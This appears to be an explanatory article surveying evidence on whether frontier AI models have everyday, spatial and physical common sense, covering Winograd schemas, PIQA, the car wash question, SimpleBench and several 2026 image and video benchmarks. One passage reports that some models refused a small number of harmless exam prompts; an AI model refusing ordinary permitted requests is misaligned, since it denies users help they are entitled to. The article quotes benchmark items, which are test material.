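# Do frontier AI models have common sense? The evidence from everyday, spatial and physical tasks

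## What is common sense, and how has AI been tested for it?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, space, time and people that nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply it unprompted. Researchers have tried to build it into computers since the 1950s. The problem returned in a new form with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can prove theorems and write software, but they still sometimes make mistakes about things most people find obvious.

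Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), give the example of a person who sticks a pin in a carrot and reports that, once the pin was out, "it" had a hole. Readers take "it" to mean the carrot without noticing that they made a choice. To do so, they need to know that a pin is hard and sharp, that a carrot is softer and gives way, and that a carrot, unlike water, does not close up again afterwards. Probably nobody learned this about pins and carrots in particular. People apply a more general rule, and Davis and Marcus point out that it is hard to say how general the rule should be, such as whether it should also cover nails in wood, a spade in the ground, or a finger pushing through a knitted mitten.

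### What the term covers

Definitions of common sense differ in emphasis. Choi (2022), a computer scientist, describes commonsense intelligence as intuitive reasoning about everyday situations, which draws on rich background knowledge of the physical and social world. Doug Lenat, who spent decades building a store of such knowledge by hand, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that common sense amounts to tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state, plus the ability to make deductions from them. "Nearly all adults" also needs some qualification, because common sense can vary between communities. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test that more than 350 researchers wrote in over 100 languages, treats common sense as what most people in a community know, and much of that concerns local food and customs.

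Knowing a fact is different from applying it unprompted. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter pouring wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. A system may answer correctly when asked whether to serve that wine, but the robot has to notice the cockroach, see that it matters and stop pouring without being asked.

Intuitive physics and spatial reasoning matter a good deal for machines that deal with objects. Intuitive physics is the untaught expectation of how things fall, support, block, bend and collide. Spatial reasoning is working out where things are, how they connect and what changes when they or the viewer move. Many everyday judgments need both. For example, a basketball rolls smoothly in any direction, but an American football does so only with its long axis horizontal. A person who sees this has combined each ball's three-dimensional shape with an expectation about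 how things roll.

*AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* (Marcus and Davis, 2025) notes that some psychologists suspect the brain does this with something like a video game's physics engine. That would be one kind of world model, an internal representation of a situation that a person or machine can use to predict what happens next. Grounding is the link between words and the things, sensations or actions they stand for, and it need not start from words. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Communications of the ACM that "you can have common sense without any ability to speak language."

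People also apply two different standards when they say that a system "has" common sense. The weaker standard requires it to usually answer everyday questions correctly, while the stronger requires it to do so reliably, including in unfamiliar situations. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes a similar distinction between models that plainly fail a task and models whose performance seems adequate but proves unstable. Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from this difference in standards, since a score of 95% can meet the weaker one without showing that the system meets the stronger one.

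### From McCarthy to the 2015 survey

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", put common sense on the field's agenda with *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He wrote that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. The words "for itself" already imply that the program uses its knowledge unprompted. His proposed program, the advice taker, would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, so a user could improve its behavior by telling it facts, much as one instructs a person, without knowing much about how it worked inside.

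Pat Hayes later applied this approach to the physical world in "The Naïve Physics Manifesto" and an essay on how to represent liquids. In 1984, Lenat began CYC, a ten-year plan to encode by hand the contents of 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader must already know to follow them. The project ran decades past its schedule. Its public version of June 2012 held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only sorted things into categories. Davis and Marcus found no published systematic evaluation of CYC and could not tell what fraction of it dealt with common sense.

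Their survey credited the field with solid theories of categories, time, actions and their effects, and the direction in which linked quantities change. Beyond those areas, it identified five obstacles, including the pin-and-carrot difficulty of choosing how general a rule should be. Researchers had barely studied some domains, such as the everyday understanding of social institutions. Most everyday conclusions are plausible rather than certain, and no theory covered all the ways people reach them. Scenes that look simple can also be logically complex. For example, a viewer of *The Godfather* who sees the horse's head in the bed understands that Hagen foresaw that Woltz would realize that Hagen had put it there to make him realize how easily Hagen could have him killed.

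The remaining obstacle is the "long tail", the vast number of situations that each almost never come up. A system reaches a mediocre level quickly by handling the few situations that come up constantly, then improves more and more slowly because the rest are so numerous and rare. The cockroach in the wine glass is one of these, and few texts mention it.

Davis and Marcus regarded statistics from large collections of text as a crude proxy for common sense. When they tried Google Translate in June 2015, it chose the right German verbs for an electrician who is working and a telephone that is working. When a few extra words separated the noun from the verb, it used the telephone's verb for the electrician and the electrician's verb for the telephone. This kind of shortcut, based on familiar wording rather than the situation described, is called a surface heuristic.

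### Winograd schemas, WinoGrande and PIQA

The computer scientist Hector Levesque designed the best-known test of common sense to defeat such heuristics. He proposed it in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In the standard case, a trophy does not fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. The pronoun refers to the trophy if the word is "large" and to the suitcase if the word is "small".

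*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history co-written by several of the test's builders, explains why the test seemed to demand understanding. Any clue other than the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences of a pair, so it is wrong in one of them. A rule such as "choose the nearer noun" therefore scores exactly 50%, no better than chance. The rules also excluded pairs that could be solved by word association, such as one about a racecar and a school bus with "fast" as the changed word. Solving the example about fitting therefore apparently required knowing that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container is too small.

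The test remained difficult for AI systems for some years. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. After language models trained on large amounts of text arrived, the best score on the standard 273 sentences rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues do not think this shows that machines have acquired common sense. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word association was enough to resolve the pronoun. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and the owner must get "it" repaired, the word "repaired" is associated with roofs. The scores of later models are also hard to interpret because the models may have seen the test in training. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large public collection of training text contains 58.2% of it. A more basic problem was the designers'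 assumption that a machine would have to use common sense to resolve the pronouns, as people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding, and Kocijan and colleagues concede that he was right.

Leora Morgenstern, who also helped build the test, gave the systems slightly more credit. She told Communications of the ACM that the statistics of written text turned out to contain what a system needs to work out what the pronouns refer to, and that they reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists." This is a real concession on the weaker standard, but it doesn't show that systems meet the stronger one.

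In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test because they suspected that models were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. They collected about 44,000 new problems from crowd workers and filtered them. The filter uses a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers, trains 64 very simple classifiers on random portions of the set, and removes problems that these classifiers get right at least 75% of the time. It repeats this until it finds few such problems. About 12,000 problems remained. People scored 94.0%, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. By 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reached 87.5%, closing more than half of the gap.

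Gevers and colleagues then reworded the WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came last, which should make no difference to anyone who understands them. All ten open models they tested did worse. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers found little sign that memorized questions had inflated the original scores, so leakage probably doesn't explain the drop. Some of it may come from the scoring, because the new version uses the probability a model assigns to the answer, whereas the old one used the probability of the words after it. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

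A third test, *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), covers household physics. Models must choose between two ways of reaching a goal, which often differ by only a word or two. In one example, the goal is to lift an egg yolk with a plastic bottle. One option is to squeeze the bottle, press it to the yolk and release; the other is to press it to the yolk and keep pushing. Bisk and colleagues expected text to be a poor source of this knowledge because of reporting bias: people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. In 2019 people scored 94.9% and the best model 77.1%.

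That gap has closed. LLM Reference's *PIQA* leaderboard lists Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base at 96.0% in November 2026. The comparison understates the change, since the 2019 models had trained on about 16,000 PIQA questions and Baidu's model was given five examples. Bisk and colleagues had acknowledged that systems trained on enough of the web might pass the human score. On *Global PIQA*, some models average over 90% across languages, but even the best commercial model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best on translated versions of the same questions. Its worst score is therefore at most 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model evidently has everyday knowledge that it cannot use in some languages, so a low score in those languages partly reflects difficulty understanding the language.

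Sceptics also have to accept some test as evidence, because if every test stops counting once machines pass it, no result could settle the question. In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers of Winograd schemas whether success on the schemas would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Kocijan and colleagues now favor longer, more open-ended tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or doing a new job explained in words, though they accept that these are harder to mark.

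### How a frontier model is made

The systems of 2019 learned from text alone. A current frontier model also starts by predicting text. Training on an enormous body of writing adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Developers add images and often video, which the system converts into the same kind of numerical input as words. A model that takes these in is called multimodal.

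Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model grades the attempt. Training makes the choices that led to good grades more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method well because a computer can check the answers. Many models also learn to write reasoning tokens, which are text a model produces for itself before it answers. A model can use them to compare the sizes of the trophy and the suitcase before answering. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at roughly the time developers introduced reasoning models and began to use more reinforcement learning.

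A language-trained system is one whose abilities come mainly from predicting text, even if its developers added images, video or practice on tasks. Song and colleagues report the criticism that language models "learn passively from text alone". That description fits the models of 2019 better than today's, although practice on code and mathematics doesn't involve physical objects. Marcus and Davis argue that this kind of training has a basic limit, but that is a separate dispute.

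### How to read a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. A stricter score is pass^k, the share it gets right on all of k tries. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on one science test and reports the average. Scores also depend on the prompt and settings, and Epoch AI notes that other testers often don't report the settings they used.

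Guessing gets 50% on a two-choice test, so the meaningful part of a score is (score − chance) / (100 − chance). This adjustment lowers the best 2019 model's score on PIQA from 77.1% to 54%, and the human score from 94.9% to 90%. The number of questions also matters, because a score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points, which makes small differences between models meaningless.

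A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same test, and its reliability depends on the group's size and how its members were chosen. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues took the majority vote of workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying round, and such a vote will usually score higher than one ordinary person. The human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, comes from only nine participants.

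If a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the model can answer them from memory instead of by reasoning. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists leakage among the common faults of reasoning benchmarks, along with multiple-choice formats and inconsistent human baselines. Testers search training data for matching strings of words, but this misses reworded questions. It is safer to keep the answers private, as WinoGrande did for its test set.

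A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top of its scale. Many of the answers still marked wrong may then be due to faulty questions. Gevers and colleagues, for example, discarded 82 of 1,267 WinoGrande sentences as defective. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, Epoch AI judges the classic text tests of science, mathematics and coding to be saturated. It suggests keeping their format but adding images, because visual and spatial reasoning still seems to lag behind reasoning in text.

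## Do the models answer everyday questions correctly, and every time?

Models now score near the maximum on the classic text tests of common sense, so researchers look for everyday questions that models still get wrong. In one that became famous in February 2026, a person who wants to wash their car asks a chatbot, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?"

### The car wash question

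Someone who walks to the car wash arrives without the car and can't wash it. The question doesn't state this, so the reader has to infer it. Walking is tempting because it is the right answer to most similar questions. Driving to a café 50 meters away, for example, wastes time and fuel. The question comes from a social media post. According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all four chat assistants in the post recommended walking.

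Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one gateway, put the question to 53 models a few days later. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 models answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk". Opper then ran every model ten times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right on some runs, and the other 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wrong every time.

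Over the ten runs the models gave the right answer 106 times out of 530, or 20%. At that rate we would expect about 10.6 of the 53 models to be right on any single run, close to the 11 that Opper first saw. Those 11 therefore included both models that were reliably right and models that happened to be right that time. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes. It made the same argument in all ten later runs but chose walking each time. The ranking also doesn't follow general ability, since the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten runs and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in only four.

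Opper also had 10,000 people answer through Rapidata, a platform that collects human feedback. They saw the same two options and no context, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich compares them with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, but GPT-5's score reflects variation in one model's answers to the same question, while the human figure reflects differences between people, who each answered once. Haste probably lowered the human figure. Even so, random button-pressing could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the participants had done it, because half of them would have chosen "drive" by luck. Unless inattention was that common, many people read the question and still answered incorrectly.

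### Is the question just badly worded?

Some people blamed the question. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example." The question doesn't specify where the car is, so it might already be at the car wash, or the person might be going there only to ask about prices. These readings are possible but strained. For example, if the car were already there, the person would have nothing to drive.

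The models' explanations also count against this objection. The models that chose walking cited the short distance, efficiency, fuel and the environment, and did not suggest that the car was already there. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

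In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested the objection more directly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials per condition. The model scored 0% on the bare question. Adding facts about the user, including the car's model, its location and whether it was parked, raised the score only to 30%. Without those facts, but with an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, the model scored 85%. Missing information therefore explains at most some of the failures.

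That instruction worked much less well inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that with the four-step instruction alone, the model correctly answered that the car had to come along in all 100 trials. The experimenters then put the same instruction inside each of two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, where the added text had nothing to do with cars. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

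Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told IBM Think that the models that fail are usually small or have their "thinking" switched off, so they write few or no reasoning tokens. Opper's results only partly support this. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version was never right, but Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never.

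The original question is no longer a useful test. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, says models have picked it up from Reddit. Opper later built a site where models vote on users' questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast both voted there to take the car. One answer cited the earlier test and named models that had passed it. If a model answers "drive" in late 2026, the answer may come from text about the test rather than from reasoning about the car.

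### New questions of the same kind

Li and colleagues also point out that a model may answer "drive" because it recognizes that the car has to be there, or because it has come to treat driving as the safe answer to questions of this form. Asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card can help tell these apart, since a model that understands the situation should now answer "walk".

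The test contains 100 such pairs. The two versions of each scenario differ by a few words at most, and the change reverses the right answer. In one pair, the only edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the answer to each version. Ten models, as available in July 2026, answered each question seven times.

Li and colleagues call the score selectivity and define it as S = p_A − p_R. p_A is how often the model takes the unstated requirement into account when it applies, and p_R is how often the model acts as if the requirement applied when it doesn't. A model that always drives gets S = 0, and a perfect one gets S = 1.

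When the requirement applied, the models were right 80% to 100% of the time. When it didn't, they behaved as if it did in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted as if one applied in 18% of the other trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best selectivity, 0.876, slightly above the raters' 0.867. The other nine models scored below the raters, though the raters' score is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep.

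Questions like the car wash one remained the hardest. When some object had to be at the destination, the models accounted for this 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of unstated requirement, such as the shop having to offer the service. When asked whether someone should walk across the street to have new tires put on their car, the models said to drive in an average of only 46% of trials. This question is hardly ambiguous and isn't the viral one, so the models still had this problem in July 2026.

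*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and decline to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

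These figures are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote their questions repeatedly and kept those that a strong model failed. They also report no human score. Their most useful finding is that models often identified the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of all the questions.

### Two wider sets of trick questions

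To test for more than one weakness, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. One kind consists of variations on the car wash question. For example, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail there. In another kind, the user suggests fixing something with the thing that is broken, such as asking whether to google the solution or call the provider when the internet connection is down.

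Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with no instructions beyond the question. Tang measured accuracy (the share of all answers that were right) and consistency (the share of questions that a model got right on every run).

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
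| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Of the two middle models, Haiku was more accurate but GPT-5.4 was more consistent. Across the eight models, accuracy exceeded consistency by about ten points on average. Tang states that each question was run ten times, but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which makes three runs for each of 100 questions. The scores for individual traps are multiples of one fifteenth, which also fits three runs of five questions. "Consistent" therefore probably means right three times out of three, and the gap over ten runs may be larger.

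Translating the questions into Chinese gave similar results. Average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%, while the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose from 77.3% to 83.3%. With 100 questions, differences this size could easily be due to chance, but the traps evidently don't depend on English wording.

The models scored lowest on the boat type of trap and on questions about what a person could see from a given position, averaging 40% on each. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but did not test this on a group of people, and some of the intended answers are open to dispute. For example, someone whose home internet is down can google the problem on a phone, and a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. All the models failed the same three of the 100 questions on every run, and without a human score it is hard to tell whether the models or the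 questions were at fault.

SimpleBench does have a human score, though it is based on limited evidence. Its multiple-choice text questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording, and require no more than a high-school education. There are 213 questions with six options each, according to PromptLayer's *What is SimpleBench?*, so guessing would score about 17%. A model's score is its average over five runs, which gives a steadier estimate of accuracy than a single run but doesn't show how many questions the model gets right all five times.

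The human score on SimpleBench is 83.7%, but it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. In November 2025 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%. By June 2026 Claude Fable led with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko.

Claude Fable's score is 1.8 points below the human score. The standard error of a score near 82% on 213 questions is about 2.6 points, and the uncertainty in the human score must be larger, because it comes from nine people who each saw part of the test. The result is best read as a tie with a small group of ordinary people. This test no longer separates the best models from people on the weaker standard of usually being right.

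### Right once, or right every time

A model that usually answers correctly can still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the newest models. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026. It has 544 prompts, 316 of them with an image. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the color of the third letter of each word.

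The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill at about the same difficulty. To pass a family reliably, a model has to answer the same prompt correctly each time it is repeated and also answer the variants correctly.

Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) had shown why near-copies matter with their *Alice in Wonderland* problem, which Kelly and colleagues cite as a forerunner. The problem states how many brothers and how many sisters Alice has, then asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is a sister too. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, often left Alice out, and their accuracy rose and fell sharply when only the numbers changed. All of these models are now more than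 two years old, so the result is more useful as a guide to testing models than as evidence about current ones.

For the exam, Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models. Besides pass@1, the score on a single try, they report two measures for whole families:

- Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one answer is right when the model tries each of the four prompts four times, 16 answers in all.
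- Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

They estimate each of these chances from the six answers, as the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right. If c of the six are right, this is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Six right answers give 1, five give 1/3, and four give 1/15. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' chances, so one wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 100% to 33%.

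The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. They averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Some drop is inevitable because 16 successes in a row are harder to get than one, but its size depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors were scattered at random over all its answers, the chance of getting all 16 answers to four prompts right would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. If it always got the same 3% of prompts wrong, repeating a prompt would make no difference, and the chance would be 0.97^4, or about 88.5%. If those failed prompts also made up whole families, the chance would be 97%.

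The table applies the first two calculations to each model's own pass@1 and compares them with the family pass^4 that Kelly and colleagues measured.

| Model | pass@1 | Expected if errors are scattered over all answers | Expected if the same prompts always fail | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 90% | 86.9% |
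| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 88% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 88% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 76% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 69% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 22% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are close to the fourth column for every model and far from the third, which means that errors are concentrated on particular prompts that a model tends to get wrong repeatedly. These prompts are not concentrated in particular families, since among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts. For example, a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture will probably count them correctly in the next.

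GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of prompts right four times out of four and 97.9% right at least once in four, so very few prompts had mixed results. Other models had mixed results on more prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half came from prompts with mixed results.

Family pass@4 is a very easy test. Someone who answered 16 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin would get at least one right 99.998% of the time. Because models score near 100% on it, Kelly and colleagues argue that frontier models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of the underlying capability. But the success rate on single prompts is more informative. The top five models got 97% to 98% of prompts right at least once in four tries, so there were about 2% or 3% that they usually could not do, even though they could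 do very similar ones.

Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. On that variant, 78 of the 108 answers were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined. Either the variant contains something that is hard for models in general, or it is just a harder question than the other three. Kelly and colleagues checked the variants for faults, but their human test-takers saw only the original prompts, so there is no direct evidence that people find the variants as easy as the originals.

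### What the models get wrong

Kelly and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sort the exam's wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting as a check and agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were involved in 16% of the failed cases.

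The models did better on text prompts than on prompts with images. Among the nine best models, family pass^4 was 83% to 97% on text and 64% to 89% with images. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest drop, 8 points. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model outside the top nine, dropped 46 points.

About 8% of wrong answers resemble the car wash mistake, in that the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. In a popular example from outside the exam, chatbots were asked how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, which is an ordinary cup turned upside down. They said that nobody could, and IBM Think reports that ChatGPT took it for a novelty gift.

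More reasoning helps with some of these errors, but not reliably. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on families about mathematics and following rules with low reasoning effort, and 97.5% with high effort. On vision families, high effort raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Some models gained nothing overall. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest. On BrainBench, extended thinking added about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but made them worse at some kinds of trap.

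Some failures have nothing to do with common sense. Anthropic's models refused a small number of harmless prompts. Because a single refusal can fail a whole family, these refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

The exam is also only partly a test of common sense. Its category for commonsense and physical reasoning has 16 prompts in four families, and another 68 prompts deal with the relative positions of objects. Many of the rest concern counting, sorting, spelling and following instructions. On the 18 families of reasoning and language, three models tied for the best score of 88.9%, equivalent to 16 of the 18, with a margin of error from 72% to 100%.

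The scores also do not estimate how often models fail in daily use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a small group had failed it at least once. They chose the prompts between May and July 2026, before the release of 16 of the 18 models in the final test. Those 16 models therefore faced questions that had been difficult for similar models, but that were not picked to defeat them in particular.

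### Would people pass the same test?

Nobody has given people the full reliability test. For the exam, four people each tried every original prompt once, without a calculator or other tools. Their accuracy on the prompts that Kelly and colleagues kept was 90.8%, below the pass@1 of the 12 best models.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often a person with that accuracy would get a whole family right. If the errors were random slips, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. If the person always got the same prompts wrong, it would be 0.908^4, or about 68%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is far above both. The estimate is crude because it treats a mixed group as one average person. Someone who was right 99% of the time would have an 85% chance of getting all 16, even if every error were a random slip.

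The selection of prompts favors people, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that models had failed and then dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four people solved. Human accuracy on all 315 original prompts was 80.3%. But the test conditions may have lowered people's scores, since someone with a calculator and a reason to check the answer would probably have avoided many of the mistakes. Effort matters a good deal in such tests. Only 71.5% of Rapidata's 10,000 participants got the car wash question right, whereas Li and colleagues' trained, paid raters chose correctly about 96% of the time when an unstated requirement applied.

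People aren't perfectly consistent either, so their performance doesn't justify expecting perfect consistency from models. Some of the same trick questions also fool people. When one of the exam's candidate prompts asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

People and models differ more clearly in where they make errors. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 kinds of task and found that models tended to do worst on the kinds that people did best on, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. The 86 prompts that all four people solved were no easier for the models than the rest, and on 60 of them at least one model gave at least one wrong answer.

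## What can they infer from a picture or video of an ordinary scene?

Many of Kelly and colleagues' image prompts concern things in plain view, such as the coffee mugs without steam. Other questions about ordinary scenes require inference. To judge from a photograph whether a van would fit between two parked cars, for example, a model has to estimate the real distance between the cars and compare it with the van's width. It can name every object in the photograph and still get this wrong. Three benchmarks from October and November 2026 test inferences of this kind.

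### Humanity's Sixth Sense

The broadest of the three is *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and Elorian, which builds visual AI models. It contains 522 questions, each about a different image (288) or silent video (234). The videos run for 17.6 hours in total. Half of them last 76 seconds or less, and the longest lasts 28 minutes.

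Trained annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut them to 522. Reviewers rejected a question if enlarging part of the picture would make the answer obvious, if it called for specialist knowledge, or if they could not all agree on the answer. The questions cover four areas:

- Time and cause: what happened before the scene, what is driving it, or what will happen next. One question asks what a fish would hit if it kept swimming the way it is facing.
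- Space and objects: what fits, what is within reach, and what someone in the scene can see.
- Social understanding: what people intend, feel or expect of each other. One question asks which rugby team probably won, and the clue is that several players in white raise their arms after the whistle.
- Context: the rules, patterns and consequences that a scene implies. In one picture, a beaker's label is hidden, but the labels on its neighbors go up in equal steps.

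Models answer in their own words. For each question, an annotator also wrote a reference answer and a rubric listing the points a correct answer must contain. Claude Opus 5 grades each answer against both without seeing the picture, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every point. Twenty people answered the questions too and scored 93.1%. The table gives their percentage scores and those of the five best of the 25 models in the paper.

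| | Overall | Time and cause | Space and objects | Social | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 41.1 | 34.2 | 44.1 |

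Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place in Scale Labs' live ranking with 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points, so it is effectively tied with GPT-6 Astra. The paper does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The best models roughly tied with people on SimpleBench's text questions, but here they are right only a little more than half the time, which barely meets even the weaker standard of usually being right.

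Social understanding was the worst area for 21 of the 25 models, but people also found it relatively hard. GPT-6 Astra trails people by 43 points on social understanding, 41 on space and objects, and 39 on time and cause, so its weakness is fairly general.

Most models did worse on videos than on images, perhaps partly because of how they receive video. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got each clip as still frames, two per second, up to a limit of 500. Clips longer than about four minutes, which make up more than a quarter of the total, therefore had wider gaps between frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 34% on the videos with 10 frames and 52% with up to 500, so the number of frames matters. But the model also trails people by 38 points on still images, where missing frames aren't a factor.

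The models use the pictures. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and it got only four questions right on all three attempts. It got 67 right at least once, mostly through lucky guesses between two options. It was told to admit when it lacked information and not to guess, so a model that always guessed might score somewhat higher.

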